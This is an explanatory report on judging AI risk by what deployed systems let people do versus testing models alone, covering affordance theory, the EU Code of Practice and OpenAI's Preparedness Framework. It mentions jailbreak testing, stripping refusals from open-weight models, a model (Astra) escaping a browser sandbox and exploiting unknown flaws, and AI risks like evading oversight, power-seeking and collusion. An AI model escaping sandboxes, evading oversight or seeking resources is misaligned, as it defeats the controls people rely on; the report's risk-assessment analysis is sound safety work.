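# Judging AI risk by what systems let people do, compared with testing the model alone

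## Background: what a model can do and what a system lets people do

AI risk assessment means trying to judge how much harm an AI system could cause, early enough for a developer or government to act on the answer. Evaluators usually test the model by giving it questions or tasks from a dangerous field, such as virology or hacking, and scoring the results. Developers publish many of these scores when they release a model, and some use them to decide whether to take extra precautions.

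A second approach examines what a system lets its users do that they could not do before, or could do only with more skill, time or money. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for safety research to move towards the question "Does the model meaningfully increase the harmful actions users can perform?" The two approaches can agree, since a model that knows no virology will not teach anyone virology. But they can also differ. A model could do very well on an exam about laboratory methods while its users still fail to carry out those methods in practice, and an ordinary model available free on a popular website could make a harmful act easy for millions of people.

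### One model, three products

A *model* is the trained network. A *deployed system* is the model as people use it, including its interface, tools, safeguards, price and access rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines a system as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces or content filters. Neither description mentions price or access rules, but this report includes them because they help determine who can use the system.

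Suppose an airline has cancelled a flight and a passenger wants compensation. One way to ask the model for help is through a research interface, a programming connection with no consumer product around it. The passenger would have to write code to send a question, which most passengers would never do, and would get text back. The interface is ideal for a researcher, who can ask the same question 500 times, vary the wording and grade the answers.

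A free chatbot built on the same model lets anyone with a phone get a decent claim letter, within a daily message limit. The passenger still has to find the booking number and the airline's form, then submit the claim. The third product is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself with tools, in this case a web browser and access to the passenger's inbox. It finds the booking, fills in the form and submits it, so the passenger only has to write one sentence and click once.

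All three products use the same network. An exam in compensation law, taken through the research interface, would produce one score, which wouldn't show which of the three products the passenger has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an external service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe, without changing the model's parameters. It also cautions against simply counting tools, because extra resources may be unreliable or irrelevant to the task, and some of them help people check and correct what the AI does.

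Testing a model alone measures its *capabilities*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition from a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a machine-learning system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A chatbot that declines to write a fraudulent email has not "tried", so its refusal is not evidence that it lacks the skill. This is why a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do without ordinary users in the loop, needs *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools or repeated attempts to get the model's best performance.

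An *affordance* is an action that a system makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. For example, the agent lets a passenger claim compensation without reading the rules if the booking is in the passenger's inbox and the passenger is willing to give the agent access. The same agent, running the same model, may make little more possible than the chatbot does for a passenger whose booking is in a travel agency's files.

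### The four questions

Instead of an honest passenger, the user might be someone who wants to file ten thousand false claims. An assessor examining the agent's affordances would ask four questions.

The first question is which action the system makes possible. "Fraud" is too vague, but an assessor can investigate "submitting false compensation claims in bulk, each with a different plausible story." The second is who gains this ability. A criminal group that already has scripts and staff may gain almost nothing, while a teenager with neither may gain a great deal. The third is under what conditions the action is possible, including what the agent costs, whether opening an account requires identification, whether the agent refuses repeated near-identical claims, and whether the airline's website allows automated browsers. The fourth is what people could do before the system existed. They could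 already copy a template letter in a word processor and change the names, so an assessment that ignores this will overstate what the AI adds.

The answers should be considered together, because the same agent might enable the teenager to commit fraud but add nothing to the criminal group's ability to do so.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes a similar list for evaluating usefulness. It argues that evaluation should establish whose capabilities change, for which goals, in which deployment contexts, through which mechanisms and over what period. The period is a sensible addition because people get better at using a tool and may get worse at doing without it.

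*Uplift* is the change in what people achieve when they have AI, compared with a stated baseline. The *baseline* is what the comparison group may use, for example the internet without AI. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a task with AI. If 20 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the AI has doubled the success rate. If the comparison group has no internet and only 4 of 100 succeed, the same AI has multiplied the rate by ten. Vaccaro and colleagues set the baseline at the conventional tools people already have, which seems right for a question about real-world harm, since real wrongdoers have search engines.

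*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what existing tools already make possible. It depends on uplift, how many people would use the help, and how much damage each could do, so a slight uplift for a million users may add more risk than a large one for ten. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits harmful use. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary of European rules, lists filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access, among others. Refusal training changes the model itself, while filters, monitoring and account checks are added around it. This difference matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because people can run a private copy without the developer's filters and account checks.

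### Two meanings of "affordance"

Two groups of researchers use the word "affordance" for different things, which causes confusion. The psychologist James Gibson coined it for what an environment offers to whoever acts in it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. It then describes a self-driving car that perceives affordances such as stopping for pedestrians or accelerating through a junction. Both examples fit Gibson's definition, because whoever acts can be a person or a machine.

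In the study of technology, "affordance" usually refers to something a technology offers a person. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), for instance, uses the word for the way generative AI systems make it natural for users to experience the output as if somebody meant it. The claim is about users' experience, and it holds whether or not anyone meant the output.

Some AI safety researchers put the AI system in the slot. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has, such as internet access. They use the idea to divide capabilities into kinds:

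- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of resources. A chatbot in cold storage, on a disk that nobody has loaded, keeps all of these.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the resources it has. The stored chatbot has none, and a running one with no internet connection cannot browse the web.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with resources it could get hold of from where it stands. The example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with a browser, find a calculator.

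Under this scheme, connecting a system to the internet doesn't change its absolute capabilities but expands the other two kinds. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that any decision to expand an AI system's affordances should be audited, just like a decision to train a bigger model.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) build on that definition in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, which covers situations where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They focus on affordances because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would lead to such a situation, or at what level. Access is easier to assess. An AI system without the infrastructure to send email cannot use any emailing skill it has, and one that can create cloud accounts may be able to allocate computing resources to itself. They distinguish affordances from *permissions*, which are the authorisations a system has.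 For example, an agent might have technical access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts there, but not to publish any.

Researchers still use this second meaning. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a scoring guide for test scenarios that rates "action affordances" from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad, direct powers to act. Writers on agents also differ on what counts as a capability and what counts as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts an agent's components and design as affordances and the execution of code as a capability, whereas Stix and colleagues count letting a system run code as an affordance.

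The two main meanings overlap. When a passenger gives an agent access to an inbox, the AI gains a resource and the passenger gains an action at once. Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances, and their example of the danger is malicious actors getting hold of an openly released model that can explain how to build biological weapons. But the two kinds of affordance don't always occur together. An AI system running experiments inside a company, with a large computing cluster and no outside users, has plenty of affordances in the second sense (what the AI can use) but offers the public none in the first (what people can do with it). A price cut on an image generator does roughly the reverse, since it lets people who could not afford the old price do something new without giving the software any new tools.

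### The EU Code of Practice

Regulators have also adopted the word. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", roughly, large-scale risk specific to frontier models. The AI Act itself is binding, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

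Appendix 1.3 of the chapter, in the official text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), gives three lists of possible sources of systemic risk. The first has fourteen capabilities, including offensive cyber skills, skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and deception, long-range planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research, using tools and controlling physical systems. The second has ten propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, including "hallucinating" false information, discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

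The third list carries the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" and has thirteen entries. The Code does not mark which of the thirteen are the affordances and which are the other sources, and it does not group them. Arranged by what they concern, they look like this:

| What the entry concerns | Entries in the Code's third list |
|---|---|
| The AI's tools and room to act | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems, including critical infrastructure; scalability, such as fast or parallel running; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI models and systems |
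| Users and reach | Release and distribution strategies; number of business users and end-users; the balance between offence and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors; inappropriate use |
| Protection of the model | Vulnerability to removal of its guardrails; vulnerability to theft or leakage; weak infrastructure security |
| Surroundings and transparency | Vulnerability of the environment the model may affect; lack of explainability or transparency |

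Some entries could sit in two rows. Scalability, for example, gives the AI more room to act and also lets one user do the work of hundreds. Only the first row resembles what Sharkey and colleagues mean by affordances. The second row largely answers the question "for whom?". The third concerns conditions, since a user who can remove the guardrails is using a different system from one who can't.

None of the thirteen entries includes the comparison with earlier tools, but it does appear in the next appendix, which describes the risks that every provider under the chapter must assess. For weapons and cyberattacks, these include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and assessing that requires knowing how high the barriers were before.

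The chapter's recitals limit it to providers of models, "and not AI systems", because the AI Act divides duties that way. But the same recital says these providers should consider the system architecture, the other software the model may be integrated into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. European rules therefore already require some assessment beyond the model itself, though the model's developer has to anticipate the products that other companies will build.

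In the rest of this report, "affordance" means an action available to a person, unless we note that a source uses it for resources or actions available to the AI itself.

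## What affordance theory adds

Psychologists and designers were studying what objects let people do decades before anyone asked this about AI. Risk assessors can use their terms to describe how strongly a product steers its users and what users need before a feature is useful to them. This work does not provide probabilities, and specialists still disagree about its basic terms.

### From seats to screens

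James Gibson coined the word "affordance" to refer to an animal and its surroundings together. One example in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) is the ground, which offers support if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist can measure all four properties, but how large and rigid the ground must be depends on the animal standing on it. A pond will hold up a water bug but not a cow. Similarly, a seat has to be knee-high, so a child needs a lower one than an adult does.

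A seat's height alone doesn't determine who can sit on it, because that also depends on the person's body. Likewise, a model's exam score is a real property worth knowing, but it doesn't by itself determine what people can do with the model.

Gibson also held that affordances can be bad for the animal (the brink of a cliff affords falling) and that animals perceive them directly, without inference. Later writers kept the idea of harmful affordances but mostly gave up the claim that perception is direct.

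Don Norman brought the term "affordance" into design with his 1988 book *The Design of Everyday Things*, but changed its meaning. Designers care about what people think they can do with an object, and Norman later wrote that he had been talking about "perceived affordances". In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), he complained about how designers used the word, recalling an online discussion in which people declared what their screens afforded with "no data, just opinion". The same complaint would apply to claims made without data about what a chatbot lets terrorists do.

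*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) distinguishes a possible action from the information about it, since either can exist without the other. A door handle that looks pullable, on a door that opens, is a *perceptible* affordance. A pit covered by brushwood is a *hidden* one, because people can fall in but nothing warns them. The handle on a locked door is a *false* affordance, because it suggests an action that won't work. When an action is neither possible nor suggested, people usually don't try it.

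Chatbots can have hidden and false affordances too. A model may be able to help with something dangerous that no user has thought to request. Records of use won't reveal this ability, but one widely read post could quickly alert many users to it. False affordances arise because a chatbot can write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones. Wrong instructions might prevent harm, if a would-be poisoner spends months on a recipe that doesn't work, or cause it, if a patient takes the wrong dose.

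Gaver also describes *sequential* affordances, where acting on one possibility reveals the next. For example, someone who grasps a door handle feels that it turns. Similarly, a novice often learns from one chatbot answer what to ask next, and an exam made of separate questions doesn't test this.

By the 2010s researchers were calling almost anything an affordance, including buttons and social trends. In 2017 Evans, Pearce and colleagues proposed three tests: an affordance must not be a feature of the technology, must not be an outcome of using it, and must vary in degree. For the agent that claims compensation for a cancelled flight, the button that connects it to an inbox is a feature, which the product either has or lacks. Money in the passenger's account is an outcome. The affordance is being able to claim without reading the rules, and it varies in degree because claiming this way is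 easier for some passengers than for others. The tests are useful in risk assessment because a feature ("the model accepts images") or an outcome ("fraud rose last year") can be mistaken for a finding about what AI lets people do.

### Six mechanisms and three conditions

If affordances vary in degree, an assessor needs words for the degrees. The sociologist Jenny Davis started with four in a 2015 post on The Society Pages, a social science site. A student had asked her class about the difference between a wooden fence and a rope around a property. Both keep people out, but the class decided that the fence tells people to stay out while the rope politely asks. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) expanded the list to six *mechanisms*. Their names are verbs used as metaphors, so "request" is shorthand for how hard it is to do something else.

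| Mechanism | Meaning | Example in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Steers the user towards an action but leaves an easy way round | An invitation to connect an email account, with a "skip" button beside it |
| Demand | Makes one path seem inevitable | A sign-up page that won't continue without a phone number |
| Encourage | Makes something the user wants to do easier than the alternatives | A button that sends a drafted letter in one click |
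| Discourage | Puts barriers in front of something the user wants to do | A privacy setting that users can reach only through a help page |
| Refuse | Makes an action seem impossible | A chatbot that declines to write a phishing email |
| Allow | Leaves an action open without pushing either way | A chatbot that will write in any tone the user likes |

The product initiates requests and demands, while encouragement, discouragement and refusal are its responses to what a user already wants. "Allow" covers both situations. The responses matter most for deliberate misuse, because the user already has a purpose. Requests matter more for harms that users never intended, such as revealing more to a chatbot than they meant to.

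The same feature can work differently for different people. Davis and Chouinard give the example of a car that won't start without its key. An experienced thief can rearrange the wires, so the car only discourages the thief from driving without a key, while it refuses everyone else. Similarly, a skilled user may be able to train the refusals out of an open-weight model that was trained to decline dangerous requests.

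*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles on harmful interface design. One reported that ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chats out of training had to give up their chat history or find a request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the study's participants found it. The design only discouraged the choice, but for those participants the effect was much the same as refusing it. In another experiment in the review, researchers told people that an AI system had good, evil or neutral motives. The description changed how people understood and used the system, although the model stayed the same.

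Davis and Chouinard explain such differences with three *conditions*:

- *Perception* is whether a person knows the function exists. Neither of them knew that Google's email service could retract a sent message, which was then several clicks deep in the settings, so they count the service as having refused them that action.
- *Dexterity* is whether the person can carry it out, physically and mentally. Someone in a wheelchair knows perfectly well what stairs are for.
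- *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is whether other people and institutions support the person in doing it. A driving licence changes what a car makes possible for someone who already knows how to drive.

Each condition is necessary, but none is enough alone. They also affect each other, because people tend to learn skills that those around them approve of. An activity can have "legitimacy" in this sense without being legal. Davis and Chouinard's examples include players who share cheat codes for video games, and members of a criminal forum may support one another similarly.

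For Gaver, an affordance exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, a technology refuses a function to anyone who doesn't know about it. Their account describes today's users better, but Gaver's is safer for an assessor deciding whether to release a model, because users' ignorance is a poor safeguard that can end as soon as somebody publishes a tutorial.

### One chatbot feature, two users

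Suppose a chatbot can write a short program on request and display it with a "copy" button, and the question is whether this lets a user collect every listing from a property website into a spreadsheet.

An office worker uses the chatbot to write letters and has never thought of asking it for a program, so the first barrier is perception. If a colleague suggests it, the worker gets forty lines of code and doesn't know what to do with them. Running the code means installing a programming language and saving the file, and the worker may give up at the first error message. Pasting the error back into the chat might get the program running in an hour or two. But the office laptop blocks new software, and the manager would want to know what it was for.

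A professional programmer readily asks for the program, spots the one wrong line and has the spreadsheet in ten minutes. The employer pays for the subscription. In the framework's terms, the feature encourages the programmer to collect the listings and discourages the assistant from doing so. With the locked laptop, it comes close to refusing.

A professional programmer could have written the program unaided in an hour, so the chatbot saved fifty minutes. A student who has taken one programming course, and can run code but not write it, gains more, because the chatbot might take them from failing to succeeding. The mechanisms and conditions describe one person's relation to one product but leave out what that person could already do, so an assessor has to add that baseline separately.

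If an agent replaces the chatbot and writes the program, runs it on a remote computer and returns the spreadsheet, the assistant needs hardly any dexterity and the locked laptop no longer matters. The assistant must still know to ask, and the manager's opinion matters as much as before.

Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, give the example of Microsoft Excel, which may let an expert programmer develop software but doesn't let a novice do so. They argue that evaluators can use affordance theory to identify which facts about users to collect, whereas tests of the model alone ignore differences between users. They also distinguish between having an affordance, noticing it and acting on it. For example, a visitor may see exactly how a website's cookie notice encourages people to click "accept all" and still decline.

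### Applying the framework to AI

In *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), Davis developed the mechanisms and conditions into a method for analysing and designing technology. The book shifts the question from what objects afford to how, for whom and under what circumstances they afford it. Kozlowska (2021), a sociologist at Microsoft, argues in a summary of the book that this approach suits AI particularly well, because people can use and interpret a single AI system in many ways. Kozlowska recommends combining it with a "walkthrough", in which a reviewer goes through an app from registration to everyday use to closing the account. This gives risk assessors an easy way to find requests and barriers that tests of the model alone would not include.

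Davis's *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2023) then applied the framework to machine learning, with cases from work, policing and housing justice. The paper addresses how careful ethical commitments get lost before they reach the product. A general claim that a system is fair is harder to check than whether a particular screen discourages a particular group of applicants from appealing. In an earlier interview with Laddapong, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (2021), Davis suggested that companies and governments could specify how a system will encourage autonomy and equity, and identify the groups to whom it refuses them. An assessor of misuse can similarly identify the groups for whom a system encourages harm.

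The three cases show how to describe a system in these terms, but they do not test whether analysts who use the framework predict harms better than those who don't.

### What OpenAI's safety policy "demands"

Researchers have also applied the framework to documents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), including Davis, asked what this policy makes OpenAI's leaders do.

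They first compared the policy's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature, sorted into 24 categories. Then they assigned a mechanism to each of the provisions for three decision-makers: the chief executive (or a delegate), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's policy gives priority to evaluating biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues found that it "demands" evaluation in none of the 24 risk categories and "requests" some evaluation in three: cyberattacks and weapons, governance failure, and AI with dangerous capabilities. It requests some research in another three and "allows" evaluation in the remaining 18, which include fraud, disinformation and discrimination.

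The figure of 3 in 24 sounds worse than it is. One would not expect a policy about mass death and economic catastrophe to cover, say, unequal performance across demographic groups, yet the count weights every category equally. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that, outside this policy, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini for problems including bias, hallucination and deception.

The more striking result, that the policy contains no demands, follows almost entirely from how a demand is defined. Coggins and colleagues say that people cannot work around a demand, and they point out that the policy is materially just a PDF file. Every voluntary policy is likewise only a document, so a company could write that it will never release a model without outside approval and then release one anyway. Even a law would fail this test, since a company can break it and pay the fine. The test can't be used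 to compare voluntary policies because the most careful and the most careless get the same result.

Davis and Chouinard's original definition is looser. A demand makes one path *seem* inevitable, but people can still resist it with effort. They count Facebook's minimum age as a demand, although a twelve-year-old can get round it by typing a false date of birth. On this definition, a voluntary policy could contain demands if something outside the text backed them up. That backing, which would meet the condition of institutional legitimacy, could be a release system that needs a second person's key, a contract with a customer, or a board willing to dismiss an executive.

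One provision of OpenAI's policy might qualify, because it lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. Coggins and colleagues code it as a request, which is somewhat justified, since they note that the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

Other codings are harder to defend. The policy allows the chief executive to act without the Safety Advisory Group, and Coggins and colleagues say this "refuses" the group any power to block a decision. But if a PDF can't demand anything, it can't refuse anything either. They also say the policy "encourages" the release of systems with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational role. Dropping a label looks more like allowing a release than encouraging one.

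The remaining criticism is still serious. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or bypass the group altogether, and only the board can object. A careful reader could find this without affordance theory, but going through the policy clause by clause and asking what each decision-maker can do makes it much harder to miss. Asking what happens to someone who ignores a clause, and who can make that happen, is more useful than asking whether the clause "demands" something.

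### When a technical difference matters

An assessor can't repeat this kind of analysis for every software update. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, propose a way to decide which technical differences deserve attention. A difference crosses an *affordance threshold* only if it changes what people can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the reasoning behind it. An improvement in predictive accuracy alone does not count. (Company "capability thresholds" are a different idea, based on how well a model performs.)

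Researchers have used affordance theory to sort government AI into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. They then checked highly cited public administration papers against these types and found that 31% motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied supported. AI risk research can go wrong in the same way, for instance by treating a study of people using a chatbot as evidence about people using an agent.

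The rule about accuracy carries over less well to risk assessment. More accurate predictions may not help a citizen contest a benefits decision, but accuracy can determine whether a novice succeeds at a difficult task. Suppose a chatbot gives instructions for a twenty-step procedure, any mistake ruins the result, and the user can't spot mistakes. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the user succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). If the chance falls to 1%, the user succeeds about 82% of the time. An expert who would have corrected the mistakes gains much less from the improvement. Affordance thresholds therefore depend on the user, just as Gibson's seat depends on the sitter, and have to be measured.

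### Objections, and the numbers the theory lacks

Researchers have complained for decades that "affordance" has no settled meaning. In *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, Liao and Holz (2025) describe a disagreement among psychologists over whether affordances are properties of the environment or relations between the environment and an actor. They add that Gibson's idea of direct perception can't explain why people miss real possibilities or see false ones. The confusion persists in work on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues adopt the distinction between features, affordances and outcomes, but say that a web button's affordance is the *suggestion* that one can click it, which is closer to Norman's definition than to Gibson's.

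Disagreement about where affordances exist complicates risk assessment but doesn't prevent it. *Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026), a review of the field, still describes affordances as possible actions that depend on both an object's properties and the actor's needs, goals and abilities. An assessor can state that definition and apply it consistently without resolving the disagreement.

The dependence on the analyst's judgement is more troubling. One reader of Davis's 2015 post asked whether any objective standard determined a feature's category, and Davis and Chouinard concede that the boundaries are porous and that people may read the same situation differently. Coggins and colleagues call their method replicable, and they print the policy's wording beside most of their codes, so readers can dispute them. But they do not report having a second person code the text independently. Adding a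 second coder and publishing how often the two agreed would be an easy improvement. Assessors could also replace some judgements with observations. For example, if nobody in a group of fifty can find a setting, the category an analyst gave it hardly matters.

The theory also lacks probabilities and magnitudes. "Encourages" could mean that use rises by 5% or by a factor of ten. Liao and Holz add two quantities: a person's *confidence* that an action will succeed and its *predicted utility*, or how much good the person expects from it. This helps explain why someone might not act on an affordance they have noticed. But both quantities are the user's own estimates, and a novice can be very confident in instructions that don't work. Liao and Holz also support the theory with thought experiments, not data.

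Affordances can in principle be measured. Gaver cites Warren's research on stairs, where the effort of climbing depends on the height of each step and the length of the climber's legs. When people judged by eye which stairs they could climb, their judgements closely matched that relationship. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how often people with different levels of skill complete a task with a given product.

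The conditions show where such measurements would fit. For a single harmful act, a rough estimate is:

people who want to do it × share who know the system can help × share of those who can do it with that help × share of those who go ahead

In an invented example, 10,000 people want to commit some fraud, 30% know that a chatbot can help, 10% of those could carry it out, and half of those would go ahead. That gives 150 fraudsters. If an agent raises the share who could carry it out from 10% to 60%, the number rises to 900. If a popular video then raises awareness from 30% to 90%, the number rises to 2,700. In practice, a change in one share would probably affect the others. Some of the 2,700 would have committed the fraud without AI, so the marginal risk from AI is smaller.

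Affordance theory identifies the factors in this estimate and suggests how a product's design might change them. A refusal may lower the share of people who can carry out the fraud, while a one-click button may raise the share who go ahead. The values of these factors have to come from other evidence. Trials with volunteers can estimate how many people succeed with the system's help, and providers' records give some evidence of how many know to ask for it. Neither source measures how many people want to commit the fraud, so assessors need crime statistics and police intelligence for that.

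## Tests of the model alone, and the dispute over them

Much of what companies and governments know about dangerous AI comes from tests with no users in them. The method largely goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of extreme harm. It recommends that developers test both whether a model could cause such harm and whether it would tend to. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion and building new AI systems.

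They also wrote that developers reading the results should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model behaves in ways nobody intended. The assumption is cautious, because a developer can't know in advance who will get hold of a model. But it leaves out most of the factors in affordance theory, such as how many people know that AI can help.

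### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company puts the method into practice. Its biology tests are the clearest example.

1. Evaluators write a threat scenario, which names a harm, someone who might cause it and a route to it. For example, a person with some technical training tries to make a known pathogen. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
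2. They look for bottlenecks, the steps where this person would probably get stuck without AI. Finding a published paper is easy, but working out why an experiment failed may not be.
3. They write questions or tasks that stand in for the bottlenecks. Experts developed OpenAI's biology tests, which cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent and include troubleshooting in the laboratory.
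4. They elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best available *scaffold* (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, it also allows for outsiders training the model further.
5. They give the same tasks to human experts, because a score of 60% means little until one knows what a specialist would get.
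6. They compare the score with a threshold, ideally one they fixed beforehand. At OpenAI, the automated tests may lead to a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help.
7. The company decides what to do. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

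Testing a model on only one stage of a task can miss much of what determines how dangerous it is. Suppose that making a weapon takes five independent stages and a novice has a 20% chance of getting through each. The novice's chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. An AI system that makes the first stage certain, but doesn't help with the rest, raises this to about 1 in 600. A system that raises the chance at every stage to 60% raises it to about 8%. The first system is less dangerous, but it would score higher on an exam about the first stage alone.

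### Thresholds about people, tests without them

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on what a model lets people do. A model crosses it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond the help they would have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a new model can cross the threshold while adding nothing to what novices already get from other AI models. Crossing the threshold therefore does not necessarily mean that a model adds marginal risk. A fixed baseline is still sensible for a warning system, because if the baseline moved with the technology, each model could look harmless compared with the one before it.

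Other developers have used similar wording. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the word "uplift" in the names of its misuse thresholds.

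| Threshold | What a model must do to cross it | Whose performance it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Enable novices to create known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Novices with the model |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | An expert with the model, or the model with equipment |
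| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Mainly the model |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model with tools |
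| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Researchers with the model |
| Anthropic, weapons (2025) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to acquire and use them | Those people with the model |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025) | Give groups with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Those groups with the model |

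The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to test it with novices. But the tests OpenAI runs on every model its policy covers are automated, and the company calls them proxies. Studies with people are among the optional deep dives. Automated tests are a closer match for the hacking thresholds, which mostly concern what the model does by itself.

These policies change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording of its Critical cybersecurity threshold when it assessed its Astra model two weeks later.

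### How Astra crossed a threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Treating doubt as a reason for precautions puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them.

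OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

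OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When tested with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring added protection. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September.

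The capability tests therefore determined how strong the safeguards had to be, but not whether to release the model. That decision depended on OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards and of who should have access, which are questions about affordances.

### A virology exam

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions, with text and images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's April 2025 model o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties.

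This result was more worrying than a high score in textbook biology, because troubleshooting draws on know-how that people usually pick up in the laboratory. It suggests that o3 could give useful advice. But o3 also got more than half the questions wrong, and a novice might not be able to tell which answers were wrong. The novice would also have to describe the problem accurately and carry out the solution by hand.

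Another reason for caution is that people who score 22% on this test are still successful virologists, so it can't be a very good measure of what someone achieves in the lab. There is little reason to expect a model's score to predict what its users achieve there any better.

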